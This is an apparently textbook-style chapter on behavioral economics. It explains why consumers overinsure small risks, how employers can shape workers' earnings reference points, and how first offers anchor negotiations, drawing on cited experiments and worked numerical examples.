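A deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. US mortgage lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, so the borrowers' main choice is the size of the deductible. Justin Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most customers of a home insurer bought low deductibles that cost far more than they saved on average.

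DellaVigna's *Psychology and Economics* gives figures from an earlier draft of the study, which covered 50,000 customers choosing among deductibles of $250, $500 and $1,000. The most common choice was $500, which added about $100 a year to the premium compared with $1,000. Fewer than 5% of customers made a claim in a year. The lower deductible saves at most $500 on a claim, so it was worth about 0.05 × $500 = $25 a year, and the typical customer overpaid by about $75. Someone who took the $1,000 deductible from age 30 to 65 and invested the savings would retire with about $6,000 more.

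The insurer spends part of the $75 on processing more small claims and paying commission. Its agents earn a percentage of the premium, which gives them a reason to recommend the lower deductible.

Inertia explains some of the overpayment. In Sydnor's data, 83% of all customers had a deductible below $1,000, compared with 61% of new customers, so some existing customers had probably just kept an old choice. But most new customers also overpaid, even though they had no old choice to keep.

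Deductibles have risen since then. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that $1,000 is now the most common choice. Inflation probably accounts for part of the rise, and $1,000 is towards the lower end of a range that goes up to $5,000.

### Why ordinary risk aversion cannot explain it

Economists usually explain insurance by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, so losing $1,000 hurts slightly more than gaining $1,000 helps. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. For a homeowner with lifetime wealth of $1 million and a coefficient of 2, risk aversion adds only about four cents to the lower deductible's average value of $25.

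She would pay $100 only if her coefficient were about 2,000. Estimates that Kőszegi and Rabin cite from work decisions and choices about lifetime income run from below two to about seven. A coefficient of 2,000 would also make her absurdly cautious about larger risks. If we set the utility of her present wealth at −1, no prize can raise her utility above 0. She would therefore refuse any coin toss that could cost her an amount L for which

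½ × (1 − L/1,000,000)^(1 − 2,000) > 1

This holds once L reaches about $350. She would turn down a coin toss that could cost her $350 even if winning paid a billion dollars.

A household that would struggle to find $1,000 in cash has a better reason to want a low deductible. In *MA and Overinsurance*, Fels (2015) extends this reason to people who do mental accounting, or divide their money into separate budgets. If Mara sets aside $600 for repairs and treats her other savings as untouchable, a $1,000 bill is a problem even though she could pay it.

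### When the premium is an expected cost

If Mara measures losses from what she has now, the premium and the repair bill are both losses and λ multiplies them equally, so loss aversion doesn't explain the choice. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper avoids this problem by measuring losses from what she expected, so a premium she planned to pay isn't a loss, but an unlucky repair bill still is.

Suppose she has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. This is their example, worked out here with η = 1 and λ = 3.

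| What she expected | Total if she insures | Total if she bears the risk | Most she will pay for insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be insured at the quoted premium | −55 | −90 | $66.67 |
| To bear the risk | −115 | −100 | $50 |
| To have no bill at all | −220 | −200 | $50 |

If she expected to be insured, going without means either saving $55 or paying $45 more than she had planned. She weighs losses three times as heavily as gains, so she insures. If she expected to bear the risk, she was already half expecting the $100 bill, so it hurts less. Paying $55 for insurance now feels worse, because it ends her hope of paying nothing. She therefore keeps the risk, and will pay no more for insurance than the bill costs on average.

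An insurer that gets customers used to being covered can therefore charge them more. Kőszegi and Rabin say there is little direct evidence for this, though in some experiments people were less averse to risk when selling a lottery ticket they already held than when buying one.

Most people choose a deductible long before any claim, so the rule for early commitment applies. If μ is the chance of having to pay the deductible, the rule implies that a loss-averse buyer acts as though the chance were

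μ + η(λ − 1)μ(1 − μ)

With λ = 3, a 5% chance counts as 14.5%, so cutting the deductible by $500 is worth $72.50 to her. That is much closer to the $100 that Sydnor's customers paid, but λ would have to be about 4.2 to reach $100.

A simpler version of the theory does produce a value of $100. Suppose a customer expects to pay the premium and never thinks about making a claim. Each dollar of an unexpected bill then lowers her utility by 1 + 3 = 4, while each dollar of premium lowers it by 1, so $25 of cover is worth $100 to her. In Kőszegi and Rabin's full model, she would also feel some relief every year that nothing broke, which makes the high deductible easier to accept. They acknowledge Sydnor's point that people feel a repair bill as a vivid loss but seldom feel a gain when they don't have to pay one.

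### Acting as if claims were more likely

People might also buy low deductibles because they give small risks too much weight. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, using the deductibles that 4,170 US households chose for home insurance and two kinds of car insurance. They looked only at each household's first choice, which reduced the influence of inertia.

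Because the menus offered more than two deductibles, the researchers could separate overweighted risks from ordinary risk aversion. If a household simply gives the risk too much weight, it values cutting its deductible from $1,000 to $500 twice as much as cutting it from $500 to $250. Ordinary risk aversion makes the first cut worth more than twice as much, because it reduces a larger loss.

Barseghyan and colleagues found that households acted as though claims were much more likely than they actually were. The table compares the researchers' estimates with the loss-aversion formula above.

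| Actual chance of a claim | Chance implied by households' choices | Loss aversion with λ = 3 | Loss aversion with λ = 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 16% | 28% | 38% |

Households acted as if they had added about six percentage points to each risk. Loss aversion would instead multiply small risks by a nearly constant factor, so a λ chosen to match households' choices at a 2% risk greatly overstates the risk they acted on at 10%. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore reject loss aversion as the only cause and conclude that overweighted probabilities play a key role.

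Loss aversion could still contribute. If Sydnor's customers had treated a 5% risk as 11%, the lower deductible would have been worth only $55 to them, so something else would have to explain the other $45 of the $100 they paid. DellaVigna reports that in Sydnor's calculations, loss aversion and overweighting each accounted for about half of the gap between what standard theory predicts and what customers would pay.

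Insurance records don't show whether a household knows the true risk and gives it extra weight, or has the wrong number in mind. The difference matters for judging harm, because someone with the wrong number might refuse the cover if she learned the right one. Flood insurance helps distinguish the two, because each household makes two decisions about the same flood risk. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 100,000 US households with a typical flood risk of 1.33% a year. The households acted as though the risk were 10% when choosing a deductible, but only 3.3% when choosing how much of the home's value to insure. A household that was only misinformed should have used the same wrong number both times. The gap suggests that false beliefs are only part of the explanation, although it could also come from flaws in the model.

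### Plans that cost more whatever happens

Some low deductibles are a bad deal even for someone who is certain to make a claim. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large US firm who chose among health plans that differed only in deductible and other cost-sharing. Many of the low-deductible plans added more to the premium than they could save on medical bills, as if Mara paid $600 more in premium to lower her deductible by $500. Most employees chose plans like this, and the average employee could have saved $373 a year by switching to a higher deductible.

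Overweighting the risk can't explain this, because the plan wouldn't be worth its price even to someone certain to need the full deductible. Loss aversion can explain only slight overpayment. With λ = 3, a buyer who commits early would pay at most $562.50 to avoid a possible $500 charge, and that much only if the chance of the charge were 75%. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor concluded from a follow-up using hypothetical choices that the main cause was a poor understanding of basic insurance terms. Switching costs can't explain the original mistake but may have prolonged it, since most employees did not move to a cheaper plan the following year.

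This finding makes the home-insurance evidence harder to interpret. A customer who thinks a low deductible simply means better insurance will look extremely loss-averse in a model that assumes she understands what she is buying.

### Warranties at the till

An extended warranty covers repairs after the manufacturer's guarantee ends. Suppose Mara is buying a television with an 8% chance of needing a $200 repair during the extended warranty. The warranty would save her $16 in repairs on average, but the shop charges $60 for it. She would break even only if the chance of a repair were 30%. People buy cover for even smaller losses. DellaVigna notes that insurance for household telephone wiring was common, although a fault cost at most $50 to fix.

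If Mara planned to buy a warranty, loss aversion with λ = 3 raises the most she would pay to about $45, closer to the shop's price of $60. But if the cashier surprises her with the offer, the price feels like a loss, and by the same formula she would pay only about $11. Shops do sell warranties at the checkout, so their customers probably either expect the offer, overestimate the risk, or hardly notice another $60 after agreeing to spend several hundred dollars on a television.

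Two studies differ on what drives demand for extended warranties. Pranav Jindal (2015), in *Risk Preferences and Demand Drivers of Extended Warranties*, asked people to make hypothetical choices about washing machines and warranties, and found that loss aversion mattered more than ordinary risk aversion. Jose Miguel Abito and Yuval Salant (2019), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, combined purchase records with an experiment, and concluded that demand was strong and profits high because buyers had a distorted idea of how often products fail. When they told people the failure rate, people were willing to pay significantly less.

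The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jindal's survey told people the failure rates, so their own guesses could have little effect on the results. Shoppers rarely have that information. Both causes may influence them, but Abito and Salant's result is more useful for protecting buyers, because a shop could print the failure rate beside the price. They estimate that such information would help consumers more than additional competition would.

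The shop faces little competition at the till because Mara has already chosen the television and no other warranty seller is there. Suppose the shop's warranty costs $20 to provide, including administration, and a website sells the same cover for $25. If finding the website and checking its terms would take time that Mara values at $30, the shop can charge her up to $55. Competition may lead shops to give up this profit by selling televisions for less, as insurers do with low first-year prices. People who buy the warranty then pay for a discount that every television buyer gets.

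### What UK regulators changed

British regulators have tried giving buyers more information, changing when firms may sell add-ons, and changing the default. Under a 2005 order, shops had to display warranty prices beside electrical goods, keep a written quotation open for 30 days, and let buyers cancel within 45 days for a full refund. In 2012 the Office of Fair Trading still thought that retailers gained an advantage by selling warranties at the till. This isn't surprising, because the order let shops keep selling there and relied on customers to shop around or cancel afterwards.

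The Competition Commission went further with payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses her job. It barred lenders from selling the insurance within seven days of selling the loan. Sales had already collapsed in a mis-selling scandal, so it is hard to tell how much difference the rule made.

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference between what a car insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. In September 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began requiring car dealers to give customers information about GAP insurance and then wait two days before selling it to them. In its 2018 evaluation, the FCA estimated that the delay had reduced dealers' GAP sales by about a fifth. Some customers probably used the time to find cheaper cover or decide they didn't need any, but others may have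 wanted the insurance and never got round to buying it.

In April 2016 the FCA also banned firms from preselecting add-on insurance for customers. The ban protects customers who would not have noticed a pre-ticked box, but not those who tick the box themselves because they overestimate the risk.

GAP insurance remained poor value even with both rules in force. In early 2024 the FCA reported that insurers were paying out only 6% of GAP premiums in claims, while some paid up to 70% in commission to dealers and other sellers. Firms covering most of the market then agreed to suspend sales.

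## Employers who set workers' earnings expectations

A worker who dreads earning less than she expected can work longer to avoid it. An employer who can raise her expectations may therefore get more work out of her at the same rate of pay.

### When to stop working

Suppose Mara checks forms for 20 cents each and can stop whenever she likes. Afterwards, a coin toss decides whether she gets her earnings or a fixed payment whose size she knew from the start. Each form tires her more than the last, so she would need at least half a cent to make the first worth doing, one cent for the second, a cent and a half for the third, and so on.

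Each form adds 20 cents to earnings that she has an even chance of receiving, so it is worth 10 cents on average. Without loss aversion, she stops after the 20th form, because 10 cents is exactly enough to make up for the effort that form takes. The size of the fixed payment makes no difference, because her work doesn't affect whether she gets it.

With η = 1 and λ = 3, she also cares about the gap between the two amounts, because she will be disappointed if she gets the smaller one. Under the rule for people who commit early, and with even odds, the gap lowers her total by half its size. While her earnings are below the fixed payment, completing another form narrows the gap by 20 cents, which is worth an extra 10 cents to her. Once her earnings exceed the fixed payment, another form widens the gap, and the added risk of disappointment cancels out the pay.

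She therefore stops at 15 forms if the fixed payment is $3 and at 35 if it is $7. With the $7 payment, the last 15 forms cost her $2.10 in effort and bring in only $1.50 on average, but they also reduce her expected disappointment by $1.50.

This employer has not exploited her, because the larger fixed payment leaves her better off overall. The employer could raise her expectations more cheaply with talk alone, for instance by exaggerating what most workers earn.

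### Two sealed envelopes

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, ran an experiment much like this with 120 students in Bonn. Each student sat alone in a room and counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for up to an hour, earning 20 cents a table. Beforehand, students chose one of two closed envelopes. One entitled them to their earnings, and the other to a fixed payment of €3 or €7, which the researchers had set at random. They opened the envelope only after they stopped working.

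Students with the €7 payment stopped at €9.22 on average, 25% more than the €7.37 average for students with the €3 payment. Many stopped at exactly their fixed payment. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3, compared with under 2% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 17% stopped at €7, compared with 3% of the €3 group. Everyone had arrived with the same status quo, so gains and losses measured from it can't explain the difference.

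Abeler and colleagues tested whether students might have stopped at €3 just because the instructions kept mentioning it. For another group, they relabelled the envelopes "€8" and "€5 plus earnings", taking the extra €5 out of the attendance fee. Stopping at €3 still made the two envelopes equal, and 13% of students stopped there, although the number 3 no longer appeared. In a further group, the envelopes held earnings alone or earnings plus €3. The instructions mentioned €3 as often as in the original version, but stopping there no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3% of students did so.

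To test whether students were working harder to repay a generous experimenter, another group was given an extra €4 regardless of the envelope. This group did not work harder. Students who turned down more small gambles, a sign of loss aversion, tended to stop working when their earnings were closer to the fixed payment.

The effect was still much weaker than Mara's numbers imply. If the students had λ = 3, none would have worked past the fixed payment, but most in the €3 group did.

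### Results that do not fit

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 published experiments with samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven produced a significant effect in the same direction. The envelope experiment was one of the seven that did not. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports that the effect among the 318 participants in the repeat was 36% of the original size and not statistically significant.

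This comparison concerned average earnings, so it did not test the theory's more distinctive prediction, that people stop at exactly the fixed payment. But as Ericson and Fuster had pointed out, students might also stop there because they took the fixed payment as a hint about how much work the experimenter expected. The relabelled envelopes don't fully rule this out, since students could still work out which earnings would make the two envelopes equal.

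Heffetz adds that some of the original difference came from students who stopped below €3 or above €7, where the theory predicts no difference between the groups. A student who has earned €10, for example, has passed the fixed payment in either group, so her incentive to continue should be the same in both.

Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) tried a wider range of payments in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*. As before, people worked less with a fixed payment of $3 than with $7, but they worked about as hard with $0 or $14 as with $7.

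Three other groups faced the same two fixed payments, $0 and $14, with different odds. Everyone saw both amounts, which removed most of the hint. Each person had a one-in-two chance of receiving her earnings and, depending on her group, a one-, two- or three-in-eight chance of receiving $14. Raising the chance of $14 should lead people to work more. With λ = 3 and 20 cents a table, one more table would be worth 5, 10 and 15 cents in the three groups, respectively. Instead, as the chance of $14 rose, effort fell sharply and then recovered.

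Heffetz suspected that people need time or experience to absorb new odds. Before participants started work, he had them roll dice, and in a later study also toss coins, to become familiar with their chances. This made no significant difference to their effort, although a similar exercise had brought results closer to the theory in an experiment on swapping goods.

| Experiment | Average earnings, lowest expectation | Middle | Highest expectation |
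|---|---|---|---|
| Abeler and colleagues | €7.37 | | €9.22 |
| Gneezy and colleagues, $0 or $14 | $7.35 | $4.86 | $8.34 |
| Heffetz, dice showing unrelated odds | $5.81 | | $6.65 |
| Heffetz, dice showing the relevant odds | $6.42 | | $5.86 |
| Heffetz, coins and dice | $5.14 | | $6.36 |

None of the three differences in Heffetz's own experiments is statistically significant. Each group had only 31 to 60 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Unless people choose their best self-consistent plan, the theory also allows higher expectations to lead to more work, less work or no change.

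Differences between people may explain some of the confusion. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, point out that the predicted effect reverses for people who weigh gains more heavily than losses. If Mara had a λ of 0.5, a higher fixed payment would make her work less. Her response and a loss-averse colleague's could then cancel out in the average.

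People also differ in which reference point they use. In an experiment with stakes of up to a week's pay, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) estimated that only 20% of participants used their expectations. More used the status quo, or the highest amount they could be sure of getting. A guaranteed minimum might therefore influence some people who would ignore talk of likely earnings.

How an employer describes a job could also affect workers' reference points. März (2016), in *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, found that simply describing a decision differently altered people's reference points by changing when they first focused on the decision.

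### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Taxi drivers choose their own hours, so economists have searched their records for signs of earnings targets. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York drivers behaved as though they had a daily income target. A driver with a target goes home early on a good day, when another hour would pay well, and works late on a bad one.

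A fixed daily earnings target doesn't explain drivers' behavior well because their earnings vary too much from day to day. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the target depends on what a driver expects to earn that day. If he knows that Fridays are busy, he expects to earn more and has no reason to stop early. On an unexpectedly busy Tuesday, he might stop early because he soon reaches the amount he expected.

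Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng found evidence in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011) that drivers have targets for both income and hours. They used each driver's average for the day of the week as a stand-in for what he expected. A driver who has an unusually good morning may reach his income target early but keep working until he reaches his usual hours. Having two targets helps explain why earlier studies of cab drivers disagreed. But the researchers inferred the drivers' expectations, which no one had assigned at random.

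Later studies with far more data also disagree. Henry Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, found that drivers generally worked more when earnings were unexpectedly high, so income targets can explain little of their behavior. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers were more likely to stop after high earnings, especially recent ones. They think this is because drivers soon get used to money earned earlier in the shift. If so, an employer who wanted to use a target would do best to mention it late in the day.

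Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* in 2017 that Uber drivers who tried to log off could see a message telling them how close they were to a particular earnings figure. Uber had chosen the figure, so the message could give a target to drivers who didn't have one. The report doesn't show how many drivers kept working because of the message, or whether they regretted it.

### Bonuses that workers can lose

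An employer can also describe the same bonus as something the worker already has and might lose. Suppose Mara will get $100 if she meets a production target. If her reference point is having no bonus, her utility is 200 if she meets the target and 0 if she misses it. If the employer pays the $100 in advance and she gets used to having it, her utility is 100 if she meets the target and −300 if she misses it. The difference doubles from 200 to 400, so she has twice as much reason to work hard.

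She is also worse off whether she succeeds or fails, apart from any pleasure she took in receiving the money early. As with a free trial, the effect depends on her getting used to having the money, whatever she had planned.

In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), Tanjim Hossain and John List tested two ways of describing the same bonus to workers in a Chinese electronics factory. Some workers received a letter saying that they would earn a bonus for each week in which they met a target. Others received a letter saying that they had provisionally been given the whole bonus and would lose part of it for each week in which they missed the target. Both versions raised productivity. Among teams, the second raised it by about 1% more than the first. The difference is small, but rewording a letter costs a firm almost nothing.

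Roland Fryer, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found a much larger effect among teachers near Chicago. One group received $4,000 at the start of the school year and had to return some or all of it if their pupils did not improve enough. Another group could earn bonuses of the same size at the end of the year. In the 2012 paper, pupils' maths scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the first group, with no significant gain in the second. The version published in 2022 added a second wave, in which paying in advance had no effect, and the average effect over both waves was about 0.12 standard deviations.

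Paul Ferraro and J. Dustin Tracy (2022) combined earlier experiments in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*. On average, describing pay as something to lose raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory, but by only 0.02 in the field. They found signs of publication bias in the laboratory studies, and measured an effect of 0.12 in their own new experiment.

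Paying in advance can even backfire. Lamar Pierce, Alex Rees-Jones and Charlotte Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses before or after the sales period. They estimated that prepayment reduced sales by 5%, a revenue loss of $45 million over four months. They argue that prepayment gave dealers more reason to game their targets. Production-line workers have fewer opportunities to do this, so the factory result may not apply to jobs where workers can choose which targets to pursue.

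### One bonus instead of graded pay

An employer that can't watch its workers has to infer their effort from results. Under standard theory, the best contract uses all the available information, so pay rises with each improvement in results. Many firms instead pay a single lump sum for passing a threshold. Fabian Herweg, Daniel Müller and Philipp Weinschenk (2010) showed in *Binary Payment Schemes* that loss aversion can explain this. If workers compare their pay with everything they might have earned, each additional pay level gives them another way to be disappointed.

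Suppose careful work takes effort that Mara counts as a $48 cost, and her result may be poor, fair or good. The employer can pay the same bonus for a fair or good result, or raise her pay by equal amounts from poor to fair and from fair to good. With η = 1 and λ = 3, both schemes below make her just willing to take the job and work carefully.

| | Chance with care | Chance without care | Pay with one bonus | Graded pay |
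|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 50% | $0 | $9.60 |
| Fair | 30% | 30% | $100 | $89.60 |
| Good | 50% | 20% | $100 | $169.60 |
| Average pay for careful work | | | $80 | $113.60 |

Under the single bonus, $48 of her average pay compensates her for effort and $32 for expected disappointment. Under graded pay, the compensation for expected disappointment rises to $65.60. The extra step gives her little more reason to be careful, because careful work also makes her less sure whether her result will be fair or good.

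In this example the employer pays for Mara's loss aversion, because she foresees the disappointment and won't take the job unless the pay makes up for it. If she overlooked the disappointment when signing, the employer could cut her pay by up to $32, whatever the result, and she would still accept. The cut would leave the differences between pay levels unchanged, so she would work just as carefully, but with the full cut her total would be −32.

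A bonus that is hard to earn can discourage a worker who does foresee disappointment. If effort would raise Mara's chance of a $100 bonus from zero to 20%, it would add $20 to her average pay but $32 to her expected disappointment, so she would rather not try. As with the free lottery ticket, λ = 3 probably exaggerates the effect.

### Do workers avoid these contracts?

A loss-averse worker who foresees how she would feel about losing a bonus should prefer one paid at the end to one paid upfront that she might have to give back. An employer offering upfront bonuses would then have to pay more or lose applicants, which could cancel out its gain from workers' extra effort.

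In *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?* (2017), Alex Imas, Sally Sadoff and Anya Samek found that people worked harder when they could lose a reward than when they could earn it, yet preferred the contract under which they could lose it. They also found some evidence that people foresaw their loss aversion and chose that contract to make themselves work. If so, the employer is giving them a form of self-control they want rather than tricking them.

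Jonathan de Quidt (2018), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, offered online workers the same job with either a bonus for success or a penalty for failure. Workers were 25% more likely to accept the penalty version, and those who accepted it performed about 0.2 standard deviations better. The two versions did not attract noticeably different kinds of worker.

Another possible explanation for De Quidt's result is that a job paying $100 with an $80 penalty for failure looks more generous than one paying $20 with an $80 bonus for success, although the two pay the same. Workers who accept the penalty version for that reason are not choosing it as a commitment device. Asking workers to compare both versions side by side, with the pay for success and failure written out, would help to separate the two motives.

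In Ferraro and Tracy's experiment, most workers preferred the bonus version of the contract. Only the roughly 20% who preferred the version in which they could lose money worked harder under it. An employer could therefore let workers choose between the two, which would keep most of the benefit without imposing the risk of loss on people who dislike it.

These experiments mostly involved short tasks, and someone who has had to repay a bonus from her household budget may feel differently about signing the same contract again.

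### When the expected pay does not arrive

Expecting to earn a certain amount can motivate Mara while she can still reach it by working. If her employer announces that the money isn't coming, working more won't earn it. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* by Mas (2006) shows how employees may respond.

Police in New Jersey could not strike. From 1978 to 1996, when a police union and a town failed to agree on pay, each side usually submitted a final offer to an arbitrator, who had to choose one of the two. Before the decision, towns where the police won were similar to towns where they lost, so the outcome was close to a random change in officers' pay.

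Mas studied 383 of these decisions. In the following months, police who had won solved 12% more crimes per resident by making arrests than police who had lost. After losses, reported crime rose by 5.5%, and people arrested for serious offences were less likely to go to prison, perhaps because officers cooperated less with prosecutors.

The officers who lost still received raises, which averaged 6.4%, compared with the 7.9% their unions had asked for. The further the award was below the union's demand, the more performance fell. When the police won, the size of the town's rejected offer made no difference to performance. A loss relative to the demand therefore affected performance more than an equal gain relative to the town's offer, as loss aversion predicts.

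But loss aversion doesn't explain why disappointed officers made fewer arrests, because their raise did not depend on arrests. Feeling worse about their pay should not change what another arrest is worth to them. They may have thought the decision unfair and withheld effort in return, or wanted to strengthen their position in the next negotiation. Mas concludes more broadly that fairness, disappointment and reference points affect how people work.

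He advises employers to lower expectations before changing pay, which conflicts with raising expectations to get more effort. A firm that hires people for a single day can exaggerate their likely earnings and be gone before they react, much as a car dealer can lowball a customer he won't see again. But most employers, like a police department after the decision, have to keep working with the same people.

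## First offers and fictitious earlier prices

An employer who exaggerates likely earnings gives workers an expectation that their actual earnings may not meet. A seller who names a high first price can profit even if the buyer has formed no expectation, because the number may change what she thinks the product is worth.

Suppose Mara would normally value a used bicycle at $300. The seller first asks for $500, she comes to think the bicycle is worth $360, and she buys it for $350. She is pleased, although by her usual standard she has overpaid by $50. In the loss-aversion formula, the anchor raised her estimate of m, the consumption utility, but did not change her reference point, so a buyer with no gain-loss utility could make the same mistake.

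An anchor can also change Mara's counter-offer without changing how much she values the bicycle. Suppose she still values it at $300. If the seller asks $320 and she offers $160, they split the difference and settle at $240. If he asks $380 and she raises her offer to $200 as a result, splitting the difference brings the price to $290.

The same opening number can also become a reference point. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), describe an experiment in which people considered a final offer of $12,000 to settle a dispute over a defective car. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had opened at $2,000 than if the seller had opened at $10,000. After the low opening they expected to settle for little, so $12,000 seemed generous.

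### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people stop moving away from the given number once they reach an answer that seems plausible. If Mara thinks the bicycle could be worth anything from $250 to $360, she would come down from $500 and stop near $360, or go up from $100 and stop near $250.

The other main explanation is selective recall of supporting facts, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To judge whether the bicycle could be worth $500, Mara looks for reasons it might be, such as a good frame or new tyres. These facts are still on her mind when she names her own price. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* describes how a high list price drew estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms or new roof, and away from its small yard or old furnace.

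Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler found some support for this account by asking people whether Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The question affected people's estimates of the gate's height much more than their estimates of its width. If hearing a number were enough to shift an estimate, the question should have affected both equally.

In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) asked people about their thoughts more directly, in two experiments with 2,121 participants. In one, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million, and received an opening price between $21 million and $36 million. Buyers who received higher openings made higher counter-offers, but they reported thinking less about the plant's advantages and feeling less reluctant to move away from the seller's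 number. Neither explanation predicts this. People may be poor at reporting how they reached a number, though Petrowsky and colleagues point out that this should have produced no pattern rather than a reversed one. They suspect that the highest prices made buyers too angry to dwell on the plant's good points.

### Does it pay to go first?

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three bargaining experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. The advantage shrank, and may have disappeared, when the other side thought about facts that conflicted with the offer, such as the first mover's alternatives or worst acceptable price. Orr and Guthrie list correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between offer and outcome for the groups who did this, but each group had no more than 20 observations, too few to distinguish a weaker effect from none.

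Orr and Guthrie combined 19 results from simulated negotiations and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the initial anchor and the outcome. They interpret this as each extra dollar in the opening offer adding about 50 cents to the final price, which is right only if opening offers and final prices vary equally. The correlation was 0.54 when the recipient of the offer knew little else and 0.38 when she also knew something about the other side's position. Among experienced negotiators it was 0.37. These differences are uncertain because few of the studies involved well-informed or experienced people.

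Petrowsky and colleagues had far more data, with 90 studies and 16,334 participants. First movers did better than second movers by 0.42 standard deviations, but three of the corrections for publication bias brought this close to zero, two of them slightly below it. There is stronger evidence that an ambitious first offer gets a better price than a moderate one. The average effect was 1.14 standard deviations. The corrections that found bias reduced it to between 0.32 and 0.56, and the 0.56 estimate was not statistically significant.

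These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, or counter-offers used as a substitute for a deal. Ambitious offers also made talks break down more often and left the other side less satisfied, and the corrections barely changed either result. Suppose the bicycle is worth $200 to its owner. A moderate opening offer gives him a 90% chance of selling at $300, for an average gain of $90. An ambitious one would raise the price to $340, but he gains more on average only if the chance of a sale is above 64%. A study that recorded prices and left out failed talks would make the ambitious opening look better even if it usually drove buyers away.

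This casts doubt on Orr and Guthrie's suggestion that negotiators might benefit from opening with positions they can't justify. Such an opening may work on an inexperienced buyer who has no alternative, but Mara can find another bicycle.

A first offer can also hurt the person who makes it. An owner who doesn't know that his old bicycle is a collector's item may ask $150 when the buyer would have paid $600. *When your anchor sinks your boat* reports experiments in which one side was fully informed and the other knew nothing, and each side did better when the other made the first offer. The effects of first offers, including ambitious ones, were also weaker when people bargained over several issues at once. Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, classrooms and imagined scenarios, where the bargainers don't bear the consequences of the deal.

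### The information in an honest offer

An asking price can give a careful buyer good reason to change her estimate. Suppose Mara guesses that the bicycle is worth $300, and she knows that local sellers usually ask 10% more than they get. An asking price of $440 then suggests that it will sell for $400. If she trusts her guess and the market equally, she should raise her estimate to $350, and only a rise beyond that would be bias.

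Some evidence for anchoring does not separate it from a reasonable response to information. In one experiment that Orr and Guthrie describe, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller had another offer of $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000. They paid an average of $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733, respectively. A seller with a better alternative can hold out for more, so buyers who believed the tip had good reason to pay more.

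Bias is easier to see when people should ignore the number. Orr and Guthrie also report a study in which trial judges read about an injury claim. Some judges learned that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, a figure they are not allowed to consider when setting an award. These judges gave a median award of $1 million, compared with $700,000 among judges who knew only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money.

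A seller's asking price can affect Mara in two ways that call for different protection. If the price is inflated and she treats it as honest, she can overpay without any bias, and a true figure would correct her mistake. If the number affects her even though she knows it means nothing, Orr and Guthrie say that knowing about anchoring is not enough. They recommend thinking of reasons why the offer is wrong and looking at the prices of similar sales. Mara would do best to look up those prices and write down her limit before she hears his asking price.

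### Prices from a social security number

In the best-known test of meaningless numbers as anchors, *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students products including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay for it. The students could end up actually buying some of the products.

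Students with numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the bottom half, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the top fifth offered $56 on average and the bottom fifth $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Their offers looked sensible relative to one another, although the overall level was arbitrary. The paper's title refers to this combination.

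Later experiments found much weaker effects, so this result may not be general enough to let a seller start at almost any price. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak anchoring in what people would pay for common goods, and none in how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked a large sample whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and the price did not clearly affect how they valued the wine.

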